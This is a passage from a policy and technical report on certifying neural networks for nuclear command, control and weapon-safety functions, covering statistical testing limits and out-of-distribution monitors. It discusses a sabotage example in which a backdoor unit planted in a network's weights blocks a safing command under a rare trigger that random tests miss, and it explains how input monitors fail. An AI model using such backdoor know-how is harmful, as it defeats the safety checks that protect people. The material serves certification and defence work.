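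The Institute for Security and Technology's work also includes red teams. For *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) held interviews, panel discussions and a table-top exercise with policymakers and technical experts. The players trusted human advice more than advice from the imaginary AI tools, but some were willing to leave the tools running during a crisis to measure their accuracy. Surety certification requires testing before use.

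A technical expert in the exercise argued that the effect of an algorithm's mistake depends on how analysts use its output. If an algorithm wrongly reports a possible attack and analysts treat the report as an idea to check, they lose some time. If they treat it as confirmation of something they already suspect, the mistake may go straight into a decision. A certificate would therefore have to name the permitted use as well as the algorithm. The surety rules already do something similar when they classify a component by whether it can interpret or alter a critical signal.

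Wehsener and colleagues recommend technical toolkits for checking AI systems. These might include formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program has a stated property, and zero-knowledge methods, which let a developer prove something about a program without revealing it. But a technical participant thought such toolkits would always fall short, and that "we will not be able to certify our way to AI Safety". On this view, red teams are needed because certification is not enough.

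That is one expert's opinion, and conventional certification leaves gaps too. Red teams have the opposite weakness, since they can show that a fault exists but not that none remains. In the sabotage example, a team that inspected the weights might find the planted unit in minutes but might never find a fault planted through the training data. Any rule that relied on red teams would have to specify their required skill, their level of access and when they may stop.

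The study also gives a demanding definition of interpretability, under which operators or users should be able to predict what a system will do even in unprecedented situations. Reviewers get a similar ability from reading conventional code. The definition could become a test in which operators predict the network's output for unfamiliar inputs and testers count their mistakes, though someone would have to decide how many mistakes to allow.

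In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a report for the New Lines Institute in Washington, Carchidi (2026) writes that a model reliable enough for safety-critical use should give accurate outputs for its intended purpose and give the same output each time it receives the same input. He argues that complex machine-learning models guarantee neither, even though their benchmark scores keep rising.

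Carchidi's argument is strongest for large language models. A small frozen network on a single processor core already gives consistent outputs, so only the accuracy requirement remains in dispute. His evidence from self-driving cars bears on accuracy. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and a number of Waymo's cars stopped in the street. The company suspended its service for the day. Stopping is usually the cautious choice for a car, but here it blocked the road. A weapon computer that withholds a safing command has a similar problem.

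Carchidi wants the US government to spend $1.5 billion over five years on neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules or logic. A reviewer might be able to read and trace those rules, but the system would still contain a neural network. He also wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to convene experts to plan new ways of measuring such systems. If this process produces tests, they may give certifiers a measure of accuracy for safety-critical systems in general, but the Air Force would still have to choose the level of accuracy required for a nuclear weapon.

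### A ban until criteria exist

In a 2023 commentary for the European Leadership Network, a think tank, nuclear policy researcher Alice Saltini called for a moratorium on neural networks in critical nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. Under the proposal, all nine nuclear-armed states would ideally join, but the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises could start the discussions.

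She opens with an imagined war over Taiwan in 2029. An American warning network that has correctly identified every test launch for four years reports a barrage of submarine-launched missiles. The operator, who has good reason to trust the network and no time to check, passes the warning on. The United States counterattacks, but there was no barrage. A submarine drill and odd weather may have caused the error, though nobody can establish exactly why the network failed.

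The story is fiction, but its reasoning is hard to dismiss. Real missile attacks are rare, so developers would have to train a warning network largely on synthetic data. They would probably test it on similar simulations, which would share any errors in the training data. A perfect test record would then show that the network agrees with the simulator, and perhaps with a few test launches, but it would be weak evidence of how the network would perform in a real crisis. An adversary could also tamper with the data. Since nobody can see how the network reached a warning, an operator with a few minutes to decide could not tell a correct warning from a false one.

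Surety practice strengthens Saltini's case. The Air Force requires a weapon component's sponsor to show that it is safe before it enters service. Saltini is asking for the same burden of proof in warning and decision support, where a mistake could be just as disastrous. Her proposal also has a precedent in the United States' decision to stop nuclear testing in 1992. The country turned to computer simulation and experiments without nuclear explosions, which later made it easier to support a treaty banning tests. A pause in deployment could likewise allow research to continue.

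Critics can reply that many uses carry little risk. Software that predicts when a cooling pump will fail may be a neural network and may serve an NC3 site, but banning it would not prevent a war. Lin makes this case through his conditions, and Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, agrees that not all applications are risky and that some, such as training, may be beneficial. This objection defeats a ban on every neural network in NC3, but it is much weaker against a ban limited to critical functions, which is how Saltini first states her proposal, although she later refers to NC3 systems in general. She does not list the critical functions, so the scope of such a ban is unclear.

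A pause would leave NC3 with its existing rule-based software, which Saltini acknowledges performs poorly in unpredictable situations. If a neural network could resolve conflicting signals faster and give leaders more time to think, keeping the old software would carry its own risk. Nobody has published figures that would let a government compare that risk with the risk of adopting a network.

Lin also objects that no country could verify an international agreement. Satellites can detect missile silos and seismometers can detect underground nuclear explosions, but neither can show whether a warning computer contains a neural network. Even an inspector with access to the computer might not be able to tell, since a determined government could disguise its code's purpose. This is a serious problem for a treaty among nine rivals, but it matters less for a country that stops on its own because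 it doubts the technology.

Lin gives the example of a training tape that somebody loaded into an operational US warning computer in November 1979, causing it to report an attack. Lin thinks that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported an attack too, because a realistic tape contains exactly the data that a real attack would produce. Since the conventional system made the same error, the example supports the moratorium less than it first seems to. It shows that warnings need a check from outside the sensor data, whatever kind of software processes that data.

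American policy has been moving away from a pause. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, note that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI directly. In its 2025 statement to Congress, Strategic Command asked for data scientists and looked for ways to bring machine learning into "the nuclear systems architecture". Mishra and Reiner's primer describes the technology and proposes no criteria, but it notes that planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they could follow and verify.

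The present rules already impose something like a moratorium on neural networks in the critical signal path of an Air Force weapon, because a network cannot meet them and would need a deviation. Saltini's proposal would therefore make the most difference earlier in the chain, in warning and decision support. It would also be the easiest proposal to apply, since an official could reject any neural network in a function on the critical list. Deciding when to lift the ban would be harder. Saltini would keep it until governments have "a robust set of criteria" for deployment or until the models become substantially more interpretable and reliable. Elsewhere in the commentary she sets a much higher bar, asking for technology that is "fully explainable".

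By 2025 Saltini was trying to define the criteria, proposing thresholds that depend on the technology's weaknesses, its role in or near NC3, and the amount of human control and redundancy around it. Her central threshold is that an AI failure should never have catastrophic consequences. She gives no numerical limit, and taken literally the threshold is stricter than the surety rules, which accept very small probabilities of disaster.

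A certifier could still use it as a design rule by assuming that the network gives the worst possible output at the worst possible moment, then checking that the rest of the system prevents a catastrophe. For the safing network, an unnecessary command would merely make the weapon unavailable. The dangerous error is failing to issue a command when one is needed, so the conventional threshold checks would have to catch every fault that could lead to disaster. If they did, the network could pass without anybody understanding its weights, but safety would not depend on the network. If they missed some faults, the rule would exclude the network, even though those are the faults engineers most wanted it to find.

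The proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Most specific element | Grade | What a certifier would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin | Six conditions that lower risk | Principle | Which conditions are essential |
| McDonnell and colleagues | A list of possible failures | Principle, with an outline of a process | A test and a limit for each failure |
| Carchidi | Funded research and new measures | Process | The measures, and the accuracy required |
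| Federation of American Scientists | Three assessments and the bodies to run them | Process and kinds of test | Acceptable results |
| Wehsener and colleagues | Red teams and verification toolkits | Kinds of test | A rule for when testing may stop |
| Saltini, 2023 | No neural networks in critical NC3 | Ban | A list of critical functions, and criteria for ending the ban |
| Saltini, 2025 | No AI failure may be catastrophic | Principle in the form of a pass mark | An agreed way to show compliance |

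### Official steps

An official criterion is most likely to appear in the new edition of the Air Force software manual. According to the Air Force Safety Center, Loren Teigland, one of its software surety engineers, led the conference to rewrite the manual, so the people revising the current clauses are the ones who understand them. It is not public whether they discussed machine-learning components.

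A meeting transcript from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear power, lists a talk by Benjamin Schumeg, a software quality lead at the Army's Armaments Center. The talk was about the centre's analysis of how AI and machine learning affect Army safety and system assurance. Its title refers to Army systems in general and does not mention nuclear weapons.

Some related work comes from individual engineers. At a defence industry conference, Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, suggested ways to judge the risk of such systems, noting that his views were not necessarily the Defense Department's. Devoid and Middendorf, in *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*, argue that established safety processes handle general risk well but that learned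 components need a specialised process. A surety office could borrow from this work, but it would first have to adapt it to critical signals and to an adversary who may have planted a fault.

Ahrens and colleagues require either a validated solution or a human in the workflow for high-consequence decisions. This remains a general principle until someone defines "validated". Sandia's scale for grading the evidence behind a computer model could help define the term.

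The Air Force could also derive a pass mark from its lifetime limit of one in a million on the chance of an inadvertent prearm command. If a network handled that command, the Safety Center could assign it a tenth of the limit and leave the rest for wiring, switches and other software. The developer would then have to show that the network's lifetime chance of causing an inadvertent prearm command is no more than one in ten million.

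## Statistical testing: how many trials a probability claim needs

A developer could try to support a limit such as one in ten million by running the network many times and counting its mistakes. This gives statistical assurance, a bound on the probability of failure at a stated confidence, based on tests on sampled inputs. The method is attractive for neural networks because it does not require anyone to understand the weights. But demonstrating a small probability takes a very large number of trials, and the calculation depends on assumptions that are hard to satisfy for nuclear weapons.

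### From failure-free trials to a bound

Suppose a component fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the others. The component passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If a tester accepts only components that pass 299 trials in a row, a component with a p of 1% would be accepted slightly less than 5% of the time.

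Testers who want confidence C that the failure probability is below p need enough trials to bring (1 − p)ⁿ down to 1 − C. Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. At 95% confidence, ln(1 − C) is about −3, so the number of trials is close to 3/p. At 99% confidence, the number of trials is about 4.6/p.

| Failure probability to exclude | Failure-free trials at 95% confidence | Time at one trial a second |
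|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 8 hours |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in ten million | about 30 million | 11 months |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 95 years |

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that a classical claim of 95% confidence means a component that misses the limit would have had no more than a 5% chance of passing every test. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the component meets the limit.

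A test that allows one failure needs about 58% more trials than a test that allows none. The chance of seeing at most one failure in n trials is about (1 + np) × e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np reaches 4.74. The testers therefore need about 4.7/p trials, or 4.7 million for a limit of one in a million. They also have to decide before the test starts whether to allow a failure. If they plan for 3 million trials with no failures and extend the test only because one occurs, a component exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

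There is another complication, because the surety limits mostly count events over a lifetime, while a trial covers one decision. If a network makes N decisions in its lifetime and its share of the limit is one in ten million, each decision may fail with a probability of only about 10⁻⁷/N. The cost grows quickly, even at a thousand trials a second:

| Decisions over the lifetime | Permitted failure probability per decision | Time to test at 95% confidence |
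|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁷ | 8 hours |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹¹ | 9.5 years |
| 100 million | 10⁻¹⁵ | 95,000 years |

A network that checked a circuit once a second would make 100 million decisions in a little over three years of operation.

### Why more testing does not solve the problem

In 1993, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli made the classic case against such tests in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They were writing about conventional programs, and listed the arming of nuclear warheads among the uses that worried them. They considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. At that limit, one copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

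They then looked at two ways around this. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the requirement, and the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear. A developer who retrains a network after every failure faces the same slowdown, and retraining may also introduce new failures.

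The other way is to run several versions of a program and take a majority vote. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and they fail independently, the majority will be wrong on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Several networks trained on the same recordings would probably also fail together, because they would all lack the same examples.

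Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. The example network with 161 parameters may fit it. A modern processor could run that network about a million times a second, so 3 billion trials would take less than an hour. The testers would still need 3 billion independent and realistic sets of readings, and the right answer for each.

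Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a perfect run. Starting with no opinion about the failure rate, an observer who has watched a program run for time t₀ without failure should give it a probability of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of running for a further time t. After 1,000 perfect hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To expect a billion hours with the same even odds, the observer must first watch a billion.

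These limits apply to all complex software, so in some respects a network is no harder to certify than the code it would replace. Littlewood and Strigini quote civil aircraft guidance that set no numerical limits on software errors because no available method could support them. Certifiers relied on good engineering practice instead, which Littlewood and Strigini considered insufficient. A sponsor whose network needs an Air Force deviation does not have that option and must produce a number, which nobody could do for conventional code either.

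The civilian nuclear industry has made only modest claims of this kind. British guidelines in the early 1990s did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability lower than one in 10,000 for safety-critical software. For the Sizewell B power station, Salako and Zhao report a target of one in 1,000 for the main software-based protection system and one in 10,000 for a hardwired backup. The committee behind IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, however, the committee recognises that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

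### Adding prior belief

Testers usually know who built a component, how it was built, and what earlier analysis found. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with test results, but it usually requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few people have beliefs that detailed, and a prior chosen for convenience can make the result too optimistic.

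In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the beliefs that evidence supports, such as being 70% confident that the failure probability is below some value. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

Suppose the limit is b, and an assessor has confidence θ that the true failure probability is no higher than a smaller value ε. In the worst case, a good component fails with probability exactly ε. A bad one fails just slightly more often than b, which makes it as hard as possible to catch. After n failure-free trials, the assessor's confidence that the component meets the limit is

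θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

With b at one in ten million and ε at one in 100 million, reaching 95% takes:

| Prior confidence θ | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33 million |
| 70% | 23 million |
| 90% | 8 million |
| 95% | none |

The classical rule needs 30 million trials, though its 95% has a different meaning. An assessor can therefore avoid most of the testing only if they already believe most of the conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued that an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours from the start.

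Evidence that would justify 90% confidence in a network is hard to find. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) propose drawing it from the way developers collect data, choose the network's structure, train it and verify it. They divide a network's error into parts caused by ambiguity in the data, the limits of its structure, and imperfect training. They argue that careful engineering might justify some confidence that structure and training add no error, much as reviewers of conventional software can gain some confidence that a program has no faults.

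Two of the same researchers were later more pessimistic. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write that failures of learned models are "too easy to find" for a perfect model to seem likely in a real application. They are discussing large networks in open environments, such as those in self-driving cars. A network with eight inputs might do better, but its developer would have to show that, and its small size is not evidence that its training data are sound.

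A good record with earlier products would help only a little. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, with no prior knowledge of a development method, n successes in n attempts give a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next attempt will succeed. Ten successes would give 92%. No developer is publicly known to have certified a network for the critical signal path of a nuclear weapon, so n is zero and the formula gives 50%.

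Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many more trials this caution requires. An assessor who considers every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally likely needs 4,602 failure-free trials to claim a 99% chance that the next 46 will succeed. They then kept only the probabilities that this belief assigns to three ranges of failure probability, without specifying how the probability is spread within each range. In the worst case, the same claim then required between about 39,000 and 47,000 failure-free trials, depending on where they drew the ranges.

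Their results after a failure matter more for a network, because networks usually fail some trials. With one failure, the equal-likelihood assessor needs about 9,200 trials in total, and the conservative assessor needs between 52,000 and 63,000. For some prior beliefs, no number of successes after a single failure will be enough to support the claim. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that claims of ultra-high reliability will still depend heavily on the prior. Conservative inference makes that dependence explicit, so a certifier can see which belief to challenge.

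### Are the trials valid?

All these calculations assume that each trial is an independent sample from the conditions of real use, which may be badly wrong for weapon equipment. Suppose engineers record 20 one-hour flights, take ten sets of readings a second, and find that the network judges all 720,000 sets correctly. Readings a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, and if whole flights tend to go well or badly, the engineers have closer to 20 independent trials. Twenty trials without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the network fails on fewer than 14% of flights.

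Salako and Zhao studied an assessor who sees a 5% chance that the trials are not independent and that failures cluster together. As failure-free tests accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence rises at first and then falls towards zero. It falls because, after an enormous number of passes, the assessor has to consider that the tests may all have been versions of the same easy test. In the extreme case where every trial repeats the result of the one before, a component with a failure probability of one in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing them all, however many there are.

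Very simple systems can avoid this problem. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes an assessor who is 70% confident that a reactor protection system has no faults. In this case, a long run of successes never reduces confidence, because the absence of faults would explain it. The same argument helps a network only if someone can justify believing that it may be faultless, which Bensalem and colleagues doubt.

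The trials must also match the operating profile, meaning how often each kind of input occurs in use. Zhao and colleagues define a network's failure probability as the sum of the probabilities of the inputs it gets wrong, so the same weights can have a different failure probability when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose a network always fails under a certain kind of jamming, which makes up one in ten million of the test inputs. It has a 74% chance of passing 3 million trials, and it meets a limit of one failure in a million for the test's mix of inputs. If an enemy then jams 1% of the inputs this way in wartime, the same network fails 1% of the time.

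Somebody also has to judge each result. Butler and Finelli note that checking an answer can take much longer than producing it. If an expert needs a minute for each case, 3 million cases would take one person about 25 working years. A program could judge the results, but if engineers could write one that always gave the right answer, they could install it instead of the network. On a test bench, they can avoid this problem by planting the faults themselves, so that they know the right answers beforehand. If a checker misses half of the failures, the true bound is twice the calculated one. If it always misses the same type of failure, that type may go completely untested.

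Finally, the component has to stay fixed. Freezing the weights achieves this, but if someone retrains the network, the count of trials should start again from zero. Developers may be tempted to retrain and retest after each disappointing result. If they test 20 networks that are all exactly at the limit, with fresh trials each time, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 64%.

Reusing the same test data is worse. *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation* (Anderson, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) describes how repeated evaluation lets information from the test set leak into development and inflates the measured performance. The paper, by researchers at Sandia and other US national laboratories, covers software for detecting the spread of nuclear weapons. That software is not subject to surety certification, but the same leakage could affect a network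 in a weapon system. It would help to have an independent team that kept its test data secret, as Air Force reviewers already do with their test methods.

### Missing attacks and simulated ones

For some functions, suitable test data hardly exist. No country has a recording of a nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one. Test launches, space launches and conventional missile strikes provide some relevant data, but none of them involves hundreds of nuclear missiles approaching while an enemy jams or destroys the sensors. Accidents are also rare, and even ordinary faults in arming equipment may be rare, because its designers work hard to prevent them. Anderson and colleagues faced a milder form of the problem in their own field, where sparse data and rare events can make it impossible to assemble a representative test set.

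Peacetime recordings can be used to test for false alarms, because any alarm a warning network raises on them is false, but the length of the archive limits how low a false-alarm rate the test can demonstrate. Processing 50 years of recordings without a false alarm would show with 95% confidence only that false alarms happen less than once in about 17 years on average. The test would not show whether the network would recognise an attack.

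Simulation can supply as many attacks as the testers want. It is good for finding failures, since a mistake in a physically possible scenario needs attention even if the scenario is unlikely. Engineers can also use it to compare two networks, or to try combinations of faults that would be too dangerous to create in real equipment. Passing 3 million simulated trials supports a claim that the failure rate in that simulator is at most one in a million.

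The claim about the real world is weaker. Suppose the simulator fails to reproduce something in a share d of real situations and is accurate for the rest. Littlewood and Strigini suggest treating assumptions such as the simulator's accuracy cautiously, by supposing that the system fails whenever the assumption is false. The real failure probability could then be as high as d plus the simulated failure probability. If d is one in 1,000, even 3 billion successful simulated trials leave the bound at about one in 1,000.

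To show that d is below one in a million, engineers would have to compare the simulator with about 3 million independent real situations and find that it reproduced every one. Simulation therefore doesn't reduce the number of real observations they need. They may have a better argument where they know the physics well, as with the path of a missile in free flight, but physics is little help in predicting how an enemy would behave.

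### Guarantees on average

Two newer families of methods from machine learning come with mathematical guarantees, and a sponsor might offer either to a certifier.

Conformal prediction uses a network's past errors to decide which answers to list for each new input. The developer sets aside, say, 999 examples that the network has not trained on, and scores each by how badly the network's output fits the right answer. To allow a 1% error rate, the developer takes the 990th smallest score as a cut-off. For each new input, the program lists every answer that scores at or below the cut-off. The list contains the right answer at least 99% of the time, even if the network is poor, because the right answer's score is equally likely to fall in any of 1,000 positions among the old scores, and 990 of those positions are within the cut-off.

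The safing network could send its command whenever "faulty" appeared on the list. A poor network would then send many unnecessary commands but still meet the promised error rate. For an error rate of one in a million, however, the developer would need at least 999,999 examples, because with fewer the program can meet that rate only by listing every possible answer. The new inputs must also come from the same conditions as the examples, so the guarantee again would not cover a sudden move from peace to war.

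The guarantee is also an average over all inputs. If the equipment is healthy in 999 cases out of 1,000, a program that always outputs "healthy" is right 99.9% of the time and misses every fault. The developer can avoid this by setting the cut-off from faulty examples alone, but must then collect enough of them. The errors might still all fall on one type of fault.

Generalisation bounds limit how much worse a network can do on new inputs than on its training data. A simple one extends the zero-failure rule. A network with a failure probability of at least p has at most about an e^(−np) chance of getting n training examples right by luck. But training searches through many possible networks, and any of them might be lucky. If there are M possible networks, the developer needs

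n = [ln M + ln(1 / (1 − C))] / p

With only one possible network, ln M is zero and the formula gives the earlier result of about 3/p at 95% confidence. The example network has 161 parameters. If each is stored in 32 bits, there are 2⁵¹⁵² possible networks and ln M is about 3,571. A limit of one in a million would then require about 3.6 billion training examples, all classified correctly, compared with 3 million fresh tests of the finished network. More refined bounds can be much tighter, and Zhao and colleagues suggest using such results as prior evidence, but these bounds still describe average performance on inputs like those in the training data.

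An adversary chooses inputs deliberately. In the sabotage example, the planted unit blocks the safing command when all the readings are very high, which happens in about one random input in ten million. Three million random tests would miss it 74% of the time. A certificate that the network fails less than once in a million random inputs could be true, yet the saboteur could still cause the failure at will by driving the readings high. Ruling that out requires showing that no input causes the failure, which means analysing the network itself unless the input range is small enough to test in full.

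### Where testing is enough

Testing is much more useful when mistakes are tolerable and cases are plentiful. Software that predicts when a pump will fail might need to be right 99% of the time, and 299 independent successes would support that claim. Testers could also measure how well a network screens parts for defects, especially if an inspector examines a sample of the parts it passes. At a storage site, 3,000 correct decisions about authorised people could show that an access system rejects fewer than one in 1,000 of them. The same number of trials with random strangers would be weaker evidence about wrongful admissions, because a real intruder would prepare.

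The Air Force's limit on inadvertently releasing a weapon once the lock is open, one in 1,000 per unlocking event, is the easiest of its limits on inadvertent events to demonstrate by testing. If a network were allotted a tenth of that probability, engineers would need about 30,000 unlocking events without a failure to show that it met its limit. At one a minute on a test bench, this would take about three weeks. The result would cover accidental release under the tested conditions, but not sabotage.

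Designers can also lower the detection rate required of the network by adding a conventional safeguard, but this reduces the testing burden less than it might seem. Suppose the safing network and a set of simple threshold checks must together miss no more than one fault in a million, and the checks alone miss one in 1,000. The network then has to catch 999 out of every 1,000 faults that the checks miss. Testing it takes about 3,000 examples of such faults, and engineers would have to sift through some 3 million ordinary faults to find that many. They could create the examples deliberately, but they would then have to show that the artificial faults resemble the natural ones that designers did not anticipate when they wrote the thresholds.

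## Inputs unlike the training data

An out-of-distribution input comes from conditions that the training data did not represent. Unanticipated faults are one kind. Another is the casting with forty voids, which the sorting program would pass with no sign in its output that the casting was unusual.

Test results do not carry over to inputs unlike the training data. Suppose tests show that a network fails on at most one in a million peacetime inputs. If war makes none of these inputs more than 100 times as common, the failure rate can rise to at most 100 in a million, because in the worst case every input that causes a failure becomes 100 times as common. If war also brings inputs that never occur in peacetime, the tests put no limit on the failure rate for those inputs, because the network could fail on all of them without contradicting any test result.

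To handle inputs unlike the training data, a sponsor can state the operating domain, which is the range of conditions in which it claims the component works, and measure how well the data cover that domain. It can also add a runtime monitor that rejects inputs from outside the domain. Most of the methods for these steps come from general machine-learning research, and no published surety criterion uses them.

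### Stating the operating domain

Weapon engineers already write such a statement for hardware. The Department of Energy's *Stockpile-to-Target Sequence (STS)* defines the sequence as a document that sets out how a weapon gets from the stockpile to its target and which physical and nuclear environments are involved. Some of these environments are abnormal, and the Department of Defense's *Glossary* says the weapon is not expected to keep its full operational reliability in them. Engineers also measure the conditions. In 2018 the Energy Department and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency amended their manual of weapon terms, DOE-DTRA (2016), to include a special test unit that characterises transport environments within the sequence.

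A weapon must work safely in normal environments, but in abnormal ones it only has to stay safe. A network's operating domain could be divided the same way, into a range where its outputs must be accurate and a wider range where a wrong output must do no harm. This would suit a network that screens parts for defects, but it suits the safing network less well, because that network's purpose is to recognise equipment that has left its normal range.

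The sequence is manageable because it mostly covers quantities such as temperature, shock and vibration, and because the weapon's owner chooses the container, the road and the aircraft. A warning sensor's input, by contrast, is an image of whatever is in front of it, including clouds, sunlight, space launches and anything an enemy decides to put there. In *Sandia's Trusted Artificial Intelligence Strategic Initiative*, a presentation to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission workshop, Feddema (2021) noted that in military target recognition an adversary reserves some capabilities and tactics for war. Developers cannot record these in peacetime or list them with any confidence.

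A domain statement for a warning system can still be useful if it specifies what the system cannot do. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* concludes that the Russian system appears able to detect a massive attack but cannot be relied on to detect individual launches. An officer who knows this will not treat the absence of a warning as proof that no missile has been launched.

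### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, and then of four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstructed what probably happened. The satellite used infrared sensors to detect hot exhaust gas. Its designers knew that reflected sunlight could cause trouble, so they had it view the American missile fields at a grazing angle, through a long stretch of atmosphere that would absorb much of the sunlight. That night, close to the autumn equinox, the satellite, a missile field in Montana and the sun were in line. Clouds above most of the absorbing air could have acted as mirrors, and the grazing angle would then have made the reflected sunlight far brighter. Forden and colleagues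 call this a guess, but it fits a change the Soviet Union apparently made the following year.

The system did not use machine learning. Its designers had considered sunlight and viewing angles but missed one way these could combine with high cloud. A domain statement that listed sunlight and cloud would have looked complete. A trained network would probably have had the same gap unless its training recordings happened to include that combination.

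According to a case study by the London policy institute Chatham House, the system also gave the alarm its highest reliability rating.

Even a familiar object can be an unanticipated input. Everybody involved with an American warning radar in 1960 knew that the moon would rise, but an article in the AI Incident Database reports that the radar misidentified the rising moon as a Soviet missile.

### Measuring coverage

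Once a sponsor has stated a domain, the developer has to show that the training and test data cover it. If the developer divides the range of each of the safing network's eight readings into ten bands, there are 100 million combinations of bands. The 720,000 sets of readings from 20 recorded flights could fall into at most 0.72% of these combinations, and probably fall into far fewer because consecutive sets are nearly identical.

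Most of the input combinations missing from the training data may be physically impossible, but others may be the rare faults the network is supposed to catch. The two can't be told apart from the data, so someone has to work through the physics of the equipment.

Covering every combination of two readings is more realistic. Eight readings make 28 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of bands, which gives 2,800 combinations in total. Engineers could produce most of these on a test bench and explain why the rest are missing. They could still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. The 1983 alarm seems to have happened only because the sun, the satellite and high cloud were all in particular positions at the same time.

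Coverage also includes only the variables that someone chose to record. Feddema's presentation describes this kind of uncertainty in a project much closer to the stockpile, on detecting counterfeit and ageing parts. The project has many sources of variation and very little data, and nobody knows the limits of what can be learned from it.

### Four ways to detect an unfamiliar input

A runtime monitor usually scores how unusual an input looks and rejects it if the score passes a threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines the main detection methods, mostly with networks that classify photographs, and argues that each measures something that often accompanies unfamiliarity rather than unfamiliarity itself.

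The simplest method uses the network's confidence in its output. A classifier produces a score for each possible answer, and a standard formula turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Scores of 2 for "healthy" and 0 for "faulty" become 0.88 and 0.12. The monitor treats the larger number as the confidence and rejects the input if that number is too low. But confidence can grow as inputs become less like the training data. If an input lies twice as far out in the same direction, the scores may double to 4 and 0, and the confidence rises to 0.98.

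Li and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor accepted 95% of familiar photographs. At that threshold, methods of this type accepted an average of more than 60% of unfamiliar photographs across 14 networks. The monitor did worse with a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, accepting over 90% of the examples from two unfamiliar collections. It also tends to wrongly reject photographs that contain two familiar objects, which are ordinary but hard to label. It could likewise reject readings from equipment on the borderline between healthy and faulty.

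A second method uses the numbers that feed the network's final calculation, called "features". In the safing network, these are the outputs of the 16 units. The developer runs all the training examples through the network and computes the average and spread of the features for each class. For a new input, the monitor measures the distance from its features to the nearest class average, scaling each direction by its normal spread, and rejects the input if the distance is too large.

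A monitor for unfamiliar inputs fails when training has discarded the information that would reveal the difference. The casting program gave the number of voids a weight of zero, so its calculations cannot distinguish forty voids from one. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which did not require it to learn features that separate dogs from cats. They then gave it dogs. When the monitor compared a dog with a familiar image, it ranked the dog as more unusual 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

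Larger networks keep more information, but distance measurements also include many features that are irrelevant to how an input differs from the training data. Li and colleagues improved detection by more than ten percentage points on average by keeping only the most useful features. However, they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to choose those features, and the best choice for one collection of images made detection worse on others.

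A density model estimates how common each input is, regardless of the network's task, and the monitor rejects inputs estimated to be rare. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar values average 0 and unfamiliar ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A monitor with a perfect density model rejects values far from 0 in either direction. If it is allowed to reject 5% of familiar values, it catches about 52% of unfamiliar ones. A monitor that rejects only high values catches 64% at the same 5% limit, but an engineer would have to know beforehand that the unfamiliar values are high.

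A density model can also give its highest rating to a set of readings that real equipment almost never produces. With many sensors, the single most probable set has every reading exactly at its average, and an engineer who saw that would suspect that the sensors had stuck.

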